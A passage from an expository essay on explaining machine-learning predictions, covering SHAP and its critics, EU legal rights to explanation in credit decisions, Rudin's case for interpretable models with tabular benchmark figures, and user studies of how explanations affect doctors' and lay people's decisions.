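Either violation could mislead someone who has to justify a decision. Without local accuracy, the bars can leave part of the score unexplained. Without consistency, the bar for income could shrink even after a bank retrained its network so that income counted for more in every combination of features. An auditor comparing the charts from before and after retraining would wrongly conclude that income had become less important.

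The theorem leaves open the choice of the value function $v(S)$, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice has its own consequences. Suppose a network predicts a loan applicant's risk of default from income alone, but the data also include tax paid, and income and tax paid determine each other exactly. The average risk is 0.10, and this applicant's is 0.30.

| How the software fills in an unknown feature | Income | Tax paid |
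|---|---|---|
| Values drawn independently from other applicants | +0.20 | 0 |
| Only values that fit the known features | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In the second row, tax gets half the credit even though the network never uses it, because knowing the tax reveals the income. Each row is the unique Shapley solution for its own value function, so the theorem doesn't determine which row the bank should show the applicant. Critics also question whether the axioms suit explanations.

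Lundberg and Lee backed the theorem with two experiments in 2017, using simple rules rather than neural networks. They described the sickness score to 30 people recruited online and the quiz prize to 52 others, and asked them to divide the credit among the symptoms or players. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. This suggests the Shapley division matches common ideas about sharing credit. But the participants knew the rule and produced the explanation themselves, so the experiments did not test whether a doctor can work out what a network did from an explanation.

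A third experiment did use a neural network, one that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers used several attribution methods to choose which pixels to remove so that the network would classify an 8 as a 3. Over 20 images, methods that estimate Shapley values more closely did better. This is evidence of faithfulness, but the experiment involved no human readers.

### The legal demand for reasons

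European law gives organisations another reason to explain their models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the result. National or EU law can also authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

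Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article contains the words "right to obtain an explanation". A similar phrase appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes the long academic dispute that this placement led to.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

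The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) provides a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access in order to protect trade secrets. A company that claims such protection must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

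This ruling strengthens the case for SHAP. A lender that uses a neural network needs to give a short, accurate account of how it used the applicant's data. Publishing the network's weights, or saying that nobody can follow them, would not satisfy the Court. A SHAP chart supplies part of the account by showing how far each item moved the score. Because the ruling requires a description of what the company actually applied, the explanation's faithfulness to the model is also a legal concern.

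SHAP fits the Court's own example of a possibly sufficient explanation less well. The Court suggested telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a SHAP chart does not give. The Court left the Austrian court to decide whether such information would be enough in this case.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a doctor who weighs a network's advice and then makes the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader and covers decisions based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. It entitles the affected person to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

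It is uncertain when people will be able to use this right. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

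According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so it still appears to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections, so it is unclear whether a rejected loan applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

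### How legal experts judged SHAP

State and colleagues asked specialists in data protection law whether SHAP and other explanations would satisfy the GDPR. They approached about thirty people; nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour. In the imagined case, a bank's automated system refuses credit. The system's model was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), not a neural network, and had a measured accuracy of 81.5 percent.

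Participants acted as the bank's internal legal consultant, while the explanations were meant for ordinary customers. Everyone saw a global SHAP plot, which averages the importance of each feature over many customers, and two of three explanations of an individual refusal. The three were a local SHAP plot for that customer alone; DiCE, which listed altered applications that the model would have accepted; and LORE, which gave one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval. Each explanation appeared once for a customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and once for a customer it had wrongly rated that way.

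The experts found the global plot the least useful because it contained nothing about the individual customer. One expert read it as a counterfactual explanation and suspected that it was misleading, since moving money from a savings account to a checking account would not really improve the chance of credit.

Eight of the nine experts assessed local SHAP, and their opinions were more divided. Comments ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". Two experts called it "possible cognitively misleading", while another thought it made the model understandable. The complaints were mainly about the graphic format, which some wanted to replace with plain text, and about missing information on the individual features. The experts split evenly on whether local SHAP would let a customer contest a refusal effectively, and most considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was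 lawful and fair.

Those who saw some value in SHAP for contesting a decision did not think the customer had to understand the whole chart. One said that customers would "know where to further inquire", and the study also includes the view that they could contest a decision without understanding its explanation. Suppose an applicant sees that length of employment has a large bar counting against her, checks the entry and finds that the bank recorded two months instead of two years. She can challenge the refusal without knowing how the software calculated the bar. A plain list of her data, to which Article 15 separately entitles her, would also contain the error, but SHAP shows her which entries mattered most.

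It is harder to argue that the bank used correct data unfairly. One interviewee observed that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to make. A SHAP bar can show that the model counted short employment against the applicant, but not why the bank should be allowed to do so. Two interviewees argued strongly for adding that justification.

These are the opinions of a small group drawn from State and colleagues' professional network, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. Participants rated their own understanding but were not tested on it, and no customer tried to contest a refusal. The study also does not show that SHAP has a clear legal advantage over other explanations. A small majority considered DiCE suitable for contesting a decision, although most thought it would be unclear to an average consumer. State and colleagues could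 not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

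## The case for interpretable models instead

A hospital or bank can also do without SHAP by choosing a model that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recommends this when errors could cause serious harm. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box can mislead the people who rely on it, and that on many problems the black box is no more accurate than an interpretable model.

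### How a separate explanation can mislead

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black-box model must differ from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would itself be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree on 90 percent of cases, a doctor cannot tell whether her patient is among the other 10 percent, so she has reason to distrust every explanation, and the model too.

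This argument fits explanations that stand in for the model. SHAP works differently, because its bars add up to the model's prediction for the patient. The linear equation behind the chart can still be wrong at other inputs. In the age and blood pressure example, it was off by 0.10 for age alone. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is also too strong. An exact SHAP value is an average, and an average isn't false just because it leaves out most of the information in a set of numbers. She does show that the chart omits part of the model, and a doctor who guesses at that part may be wrong.

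Rudin also warns that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions using features that the model does not use. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a formula containing race could imitate a score that does not use it. Some versions of SHAP can also attribute a prediction to features that the model does not use.

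Heat maps leave out even more. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither shows why the network would choose one label over the other.

She is also concerned about how people combine a score with what they know. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that the score already includes it. A SHAP chart that lists every feature could help a judge notice the omission, but not decide how much to adjust for it.

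### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of arrests. In data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This comparison is only weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

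Her experience with New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

Both kinds of model have improved since 2018. A leading interpretable one is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. In its basic form, it learns one curve for each feature and adds up their heights:

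$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $f_1$ might be the curve for age. A doctor can look at the whole curve and read off what this patient's age adds to the score. Unlike a SHAP bar for a network, that amount doesn't depend on the patient's blood pressure.

Tabular foundation models are a point on the other side. Developers train these neural networks once, usually on millions of artificial tables. A hospital can then give the network a table of its past patients and a new case, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome without further training.

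*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a full ranking of the 99 entries in TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. The ranking uses Elo ratings, the chess system in which a higher rating means a greater chance of beating a given opponent. The second measure below is the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset.

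| Model | Type | Elo rating | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1859 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP | Neural network trained on each dataset | 1476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 1411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 988 | 33.8% |

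The last four figures are for models that the benchmark's software tuned and averaged over several versions. On the usual Elo scale, EBM would lose to RealMLP on about 78 percent of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98 percent.

Those wins are often narrow. On a dataset where the best method's error was 0.100, the averages in the table would put Kumo-Tabular at about 0.105, RealMLP at 0.118, EBM at 0.126 and the linear model at 0.151. EBM's error would be about 7 percent higher than RealMLP's and 20 percent higher than Kumo-Tabular's. So Rudin's claim still roughly holds against an ordinary neural network, but the newest networks have widened the gap.

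*TabAbax* is a company's report on its own model, which is not in the table above. With default settings, EBM scores 1192 in TabArena, close to the 1209 of XGBoost, a popular type of boosted trees. After tuning and averaging, EBM reaches 1254 and XGBoost 1359. These scores qualify the common claim, made in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), that EBMs are comparable to XGBoost in accuracy.

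*TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for tabular foundation models, reports the share of cases classified correctly, which the error measures in these benchmarks don't show. The foundation models got about 85 to 88 percent of cases right on average, and boosted trees 83 to 86 percent. EBMs would presumably do slightly worse than the trees. Getting two or three more cases per hundred wrong may be a minor drawback of a readable model when a human reviews every case, but a serious one when the errors are missed cancers.

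A hospital may also use a model on patients unlike those in its training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which required predictions for a hospital, country or other group absent from training. Foundation models did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned boosted trees and ordinary neural networks beat them on larger tables and on unseen groups. Several of the researchers helped develop models in the comparison. The only interpretable model was linear. In later results from Cheng and colleagues for the benchmark's 98 classification datasets, the linear model's rating was 949, close to the random forest's 962 but far below RealMLP's 1206.

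Medical tabular data follows the general pattern. In the *TabBioMed* benchmark (2026), foundation models were among the five best methods on 88 of 94 biomedical datasets.

Some researchers are trying to make neural networks themselves interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable network matched black-box models on some datasets but performed slightly worse than XGBoost and random forests on another. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes a network that shows the separate effect of each feature and performs comparably to its black-box counterpart. In both cases, the developers tested their own models on a few datasets, so the results show that such networks are possible, but not that they usually match the best black-box models.

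Rudin's case is harder to make for images, where she accepts that deep learning brought major gains. *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead* (Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues, 2023) gives a favourable example from a low-stakes task, grading the ripeness of bananas from photographs. A decision tree that used only the average colour was right 97.2 percent of the time, while three neural networks scored 93.5, 97.4 and 99.7 percent. The tree still made more than eight times as many errors as the best network. Average colour is also an unusually good guide to a banana's ripeness, and brain scans have no equivalent measure.

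Benchmarks cannot fully settle the matter, because they use fixed datasets. Rudin's main claim is that people who can read a model go on to improve its data, as her team did in New York, and benchmark rankings don't measure this. She suggests a rule that would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. On current figures, a seller could often avoid the rule by pointing to a small performance advantage. Her weaker suggestion, which fits the evidence better, would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so a hospital could see how much accuracy it would lose on its own patients by using an interpretable model.

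### Two versions of SHAP

Critics also have technical objections to SHAP. One concerns the value function, the rule for making a prediction when only some features are known. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that both common choices of this function have serious faults.

The income and tax example compared the conditional version of SHAP, which uses only values that fit the known features, with the interventional version, which draws values independently of them. Now suppose a model has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and its output is $X_1$. In the data, $X_2$ always equals $X_1$, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.50, so SHAP has a difference of 0.50 to divide between the two inputs.

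| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ in the third row. Under the conditional version, $X_2$ reveals $X_1$, just as tax paid revealed income. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.50 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 on average.

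Under the interventional version, the software keeps $X_2$ at 1 and draws $X_1$ from the background, where it is 0 half the time. The expected output stays at 0.50. $X_1$ therefore adds 0.50 in both orders, so its SHAP value is 0.50 and that of $X_2$ is 0. These values match how the model works. But to compute them, the software had to run the model with $X_1$ at 0 and $X_2$ at 1, and with $X_1$ at 1 and $X_2$ at 0, and neither combination ever occurs.

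Those impossible inputs can change the chart. Suppose a second model outputs $X_2$ and a third outputs $X_1$ multiplied by $X_2$. All three models give the same answer in every case that can occur. Yet for the same case, interventional SHAP credits $X_1$ and $X_2$ with 0.50 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 0.50 in the second, and 0.25 and 0.25 in the third. A neural network's behaviour on inputs it never met in training is largely accidental, but it still affects the bars. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites a demonstration by Slack and colleagues (2020) that a dishonest developer can exploit this weakness to make a discriminatory model look fair.

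Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs, but its scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. In the earlier example, age got 0.20 and blood pressure got 0.30. Suppose the hospital's table contains the same blood pressure reading twice, under different names. Age now gets 0.23 and each copy of blood pressure gets 0.13. The patient and the predictions are unchanged, but age has moved from second place to first. The two copies together get 0.27, less than the 0.30 that blood pressure got as a single column.

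In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that each version suits a different question. Interventional SHAP is "true to the model" and shows which inputs the model uses. Conditional SHAP, which they call observational, is "true to the data" and shows which inputs carry information about the output.

They tested this with two tasks, both using linear models. In the first, they trained a model of loan default on data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced them one by one with the average. Replacing features in the order given by interventional SHAP reduced the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average. The result would not be guaranteed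 for a network with interactions between features.

The second task was to find the genes that affected a drug response, whether or not the model used them. The researchers took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it spreads credit across correlated genes, including those the model ignored.

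Giving credit to features a model doesn't use can also reveal hidden discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index, but conditional SHAP still gave that feature some importance because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Conditional SHAP could similarly show that a lender's model depends indirectly on a characteristic the lender deliberately left out.

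The reply works for an analyst who knows which question she is asking, but a loan applicant who sees a bar for tax paid does not know whether the lender's model used her tax or something related to it. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) also objects that being true to the model ignores the setting in which people use it, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

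### When an irrelevant feature gets the longest bar

SHAP has problems besides correlated features. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that even when SHAP values are computed exactly, a relevant feature can get a value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a larger value. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

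A made-up hospital urgency score shows how this can happen. Every patient with a fracture scores 1. Patients without a fracture score 0 if they have already been treated and 4 if they have not. The four combinations of fracture and treatment are equally common, so the average score is 1.5. The patient in this example has a fracture and has been treated.

| Order in which the features become known | Fracture adds | Treatment adds |
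|---|---|---|
| Fracture first | −0.5 | 0 |
| Treatment first | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | −0.5 |

The fracture alone determines this patient's score, which would be 1 with or without treatment. Yet SHAP assigns 0 to the fracture and the whole −0.5 to treatment. A nurse who looks for errors in the entry with the longest bar would check the wrong one.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of inputs. The proofs don't show how often a doctor would encounter such a misleading ranking.

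A defender of SHAP could say that treatment matters to the model, since it changes the score of every patient without a fracture. Learning about the treatment first does lower the expected score by 1. SHAP describes how the prediction moves away from the average as information arrives, whereas Huang and Marques-Silva ask what information was enough to determine the prediction. Both questions are reasonable, but a nurse who wants to know why this patient scored 1 is probably asking the second, and she can't tell from the chart that it answers the first.

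The critics propose fixing SHAP by replacing the value function while keeping the Shapley formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) introduces several alternatives, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes one that credits a feature when a set of fixed features determines the prediction only once that feature is added. In the hospital example, a set is worth 1 if it determines the score and 0 if it doesn't, so the fracture gets 1 and treatment gets 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires that a feature get zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

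The repaired scores add up to 1 instead of to the difference between the prediction and the average, so the doctor no longer learns how many percentage points each feature contributed. Someone must also decide how close two predicted risks have to be to count as the same, because a risk can take any value between 0 and 1. To confirm that a set of features determines a network's prediction, the software must check that no combination of the other inputs would change it, whereas ordinary SHAP only averages over a sample of those combinations.

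### When different models get the same chart

Another objection is that even a correct SHAP bar doesn't show how the prediction would change if the input changed slightly. Suppose a network predicts risk from blood pressure alone, and its prediction is 0.70 for one patient and 0.20 on average. The bars have to add up to the difference, so the only bar must be +0.50. It is +0.50 whether the predicted risk near this patient's reading rises with blood pressure, falls with it or stays flat.

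Bilodeau and colleagues extended this point to models with many features in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP, because these terms correspond to the Shapley value's efficiency and additivity. Whatever behavior one chooses near the patient, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that behaves that way and produces exactly the same SHAP chart. Someone who has only the chart may therefore do no better than chance at telling whether a lower reading would reduce the predicted risk.

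The theorem does not show that attributions for real networks are this misleading. A doctor who knows something else about the network, for instance that its predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises, can infer more from the bar. She can also answer the question directly, without any attribution, by running the network again with the lower reading.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, concludes that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. With the two identical inputs from the earlier example, a bank that trains its network twice may get a first version that relies on $X_1$ and a second that relies on $X_2$, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first each time, so a ranking that keeps the same order must be wrong about one of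 the networks. Calling the two features tied avoids both problems, but then the ranking is no longer complete.

### Which objections survive

A bank can address much of the criticism in the dispute over value functions by stating which version of SHAP it used and what that version measures. But impossible inputs can still affect the interventional version when features are strongly correlated, as they often are in medical and financial records.

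The objection about irrelevant features still applies to the version of SHAP that people use, because the corrected scores are a different measure with different units. Bilodeau and colleagues' result also still applies, and better software cannot change that, because the result follows from two properties that supporters count among SHAP's strengths. It rules out using the chart to predict how the network would respond to a change, but not more modest uses, such as finding a wrongly recorded entry.

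Interpretable models have some of these problems too. If two columns are identical, a linear model can put all the weight on either one or split it between them, and retraining may change the split. But the model still uses those weights to compute its score, so a doctor could calculate from them how a different blood pressure reading would change the score, which she could not do from the bars of a SHAP chart.

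## The case for judging explanations by the decisions they lead to

Supporters of SHAP and supporters of interpretable models disagree about how best to explain a prediction. A third group of researchers argues that, for people who must act on predictions, an explanation matters only if it leads to better decisions. A doctor may rate a SHAP chart highly, and the chart may describe the network faithfully, but she may still treat the same patients she would have treated without it.

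*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of an explanation as how much it improves the average result of people's decisions. In its medical example, a biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. A doctor who wants the highest average score should order a biopsy whenever the risk is above 0.50. If a SHAP chart moves her estimate from 0.60 to 0.70, she orders the biopsy either way, so the chart has no value for this decision, even if she finds the prediction clearer. If the chart moves her estimate from 0.45 to 0.70, she orders a biopsy she would otherwise have skipped, and if 0.70 is correct, her expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

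Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who has the patient's data and the prediction would learn nothing from the explanation, because software calculates it from both. An explanation can help only readers who cannot extract everything from the data themselves, which includes every doctor. Its value depends on the reader, so researchers have to watch people make decisions to measure it.

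They applied the framework to hospital records and chest X-rays, using a neural network. Making the best possible use of each patient's data would raise the average score by about 0.12 over treating everyone alike. The best possible use of the SHAP values alone would raise it by much less, and by less than examples of similar patients would. However, no doctor saw a SHAP chart. The researchers inferred the doctors' decisions from written radiology reports, so the result shows how much the explanations reveal about the disease, not how a doctor would use them.

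### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three ways to evaluate an explanation.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest human-written explanations as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people, who might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's output. Chromik's experiment with loan requests was human-grounded. Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a formal property without involving people. Lundberg and Lee's test of which pixels to remove from a handwritten 8 is an example.

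A good result at one level may not carry over to the next. A chart can score well on a formal property that makes no difference to its readers. Participants who have to predict a model's output must study the explanation, whereas a busy doctor can ignore it. The doctor also has medical knowledge that lay participants lack. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat the links between the levels as an open problem. They propose collecting results for many methods on many real tasks to learn which simple tests predict success, but each result would need its own costly experiment.

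Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7 percent. The true share is probably higher, because they checked only papers whose title or abstract used certain phrases to describe user tests. They cite an earlier review of 300 conference papers, which found that one in five involved users. Some of the 128 evaluations were also weak, because they involved only two or three experts or just asked whether the method was explainable.

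### When people prefer the less useful explanation

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a simplified task and users' ratings predict how well people decide. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and an AI's judgment of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

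In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw its recommendation with each of the two kinds of explanation in turn.

| Task and measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: share preferring this version | 62% | 38% |
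| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: share preferring this version | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made the decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Yet the people making decisions caught more of the AI's errors when they were shown similar meals. A designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the explanations with which they missed more errors.

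Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient list took more effort to work through. People predicting the AI's decisions had to make that effort and disliked it, while people making their own decisions could skip it and may have taken the detailed list as a sign that the AI was competent. When 11 other people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations.

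The ratings did correctly favor giving an explanation over a bare recommendation. Explanations raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and correct decisions from 68 to 74 percent. But of the two explanations, people gave higher ratings to the one that helped them catch fewer errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, and even 74 percent was no better than the AI alone. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but the task was low-stakes and did not involve SHAP.

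### What a doctor can check against a SHAP chart

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. It sets a demanding standard, complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. It argues that an explanation helps achieve this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

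Their example is an AI that claims there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check the claim. If the AI draws its path, the person can see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the claim but not disprove it, since a faulty path does not prove that no other path exists.

Fok and Weld list 29 experiments. In the five where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the others they did not, and in the remaining three they did equally well when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the experiments had been run. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and other tasks with definite answers, which may explain part of the difference.

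For the patient with a predicted risk of 0.70, the SHAP chart shows +0.20 for age and +0.30 for blood pressure. A physician can compare both entries with the patient's records and see whether the network relied on something irrelevant, such as which scanner the hospital used. If the chart lists every feature, she can also notice that the network's inputs did not include a new symptom.

The clinician cannot check whether the predicted risk of 0.70 is right. Nothing she can measure in the patient corresponds to the +0.30, and a network can overestimate the risk while relying on sensible features. Even if she finds that it relied on an absurd feature, the prediction may still be correct, so she has to assess the patient from scratch. The outcome would not show whether the prediction was right either, because a patient with a true risk of 0.70 has a 30% chance of staying healthy.

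A heat map can come closer to the maze path in letting people verify an answer. If it marks a thin fracture that a radiologist had missed, she can then see the fracture herself. But an unmarked area does not show that the bone is intact. Fok and Weld nevertheless classify the heat maps in the experiments they reviewed as not allowing verification.

Fok and Weld's argument also weakens part of the case for interpretable models. A doctor who can read every weight in a model cannot tell from them whether a patient is ill. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which using an interpretable model rather than post-hoc explanations had no significant effect on decisions. They conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether the user can check the model's answer.

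Guo and colleagues consider this too narrow, because an explanation can also prompt people to use what they know. The chart that omits the new symptom gives the physician a reason to adjust the 0.70, even though it does not verify that number.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on whether the model turns out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical data and the model recommends both, but only one repays. By the usual definition, an analyst who followed the model both times was right to do so for one applicant and wrong for the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she followed the model when she could expect it to do better than she would.

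### Evidence for several options

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the problem starts when software recommends a single answer. People tend to fixate on that answer, and the explanation is then used to justify it. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the software gives evidence for and against each option the user is considering, without necessarily recommending any.

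His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor selects one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour of the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change count against it. She can then examine melanoma in the same way.

SHAP could supply some of this evidence, since it can produce a separate chart for each diagnosis, and Miller lists feature importance among the usable methods. But the bars would still show which inputs affected the network's output, and these may differ from what counts as medical evidence.

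Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred an adviser who always gives one answer. This is a stated preference, the kind of evidence that Buçinca and colleagues found unreliable. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 lay people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a simple statistical model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw that evidence without the recommendation, much as Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger (2021) proposed in *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making*. A third saw the evidence for all three price levels.

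| Measure | Recommendation and evidence | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Miller's format gave the best error score, which counts wrong answers less when people are unsure of them, and it took people no longer. But the model was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any format that makes people follow the model less. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 percent of the time, they would wrongly agree or disagree with it in about 27 percent of cases with Miller's format and 23 percent with the ordinary recommendation. The two rates would be equal if the model were right about 76 percent of the time.

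Evidence can also mislead people. In a follow-up with 95 people, the evidence for one house favoured the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that price. Miller expects his approach to require more mental effort, and recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

### Uses that a decision task does not measure

Explanations also have uses that an experiment on individual decisions would not measure. The loan applicant who uses her chart to find a wrongly recorded employment date benefits even if the bank's overall accuracy barely changes. An auditor who discovers that a network relies on marks left by a scanner helps patients the network has not yet assessed. Fok and Weld limit their argument to advice on individual cases and accept that explanations may be better suited to audits and finding faults in a model.

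Doshi-Velez and Kim add that people need explanations most when nobody can fully specify the goal in advance. Developers might design a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking their medicine. An experiment that scored doctors only on predicted cholesterol would also leave this out.

Most experiments are too short to show learning. A doctor might gradually recognise new patterns from a network's explanations, or lose her own skills by following its advice. Schemmer and colleagues wanted to withhold recommendations partly to prevent that loss.

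Researchers can test many of these uses directly. They could plant errors in loan applications and count how many applicants find them with and without SHAP. Guo and colleagues tested their method on an audit task, which was to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations, which were not SHAP, raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points, but a language model took the place of human auditors. Their method also needs a correct answer to score against. There is no agreed answer to whether a bank should count short employment against an applicant, so an explanation that helps her argue that it shouldn't would get no credit.

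### What the user studies have to settle

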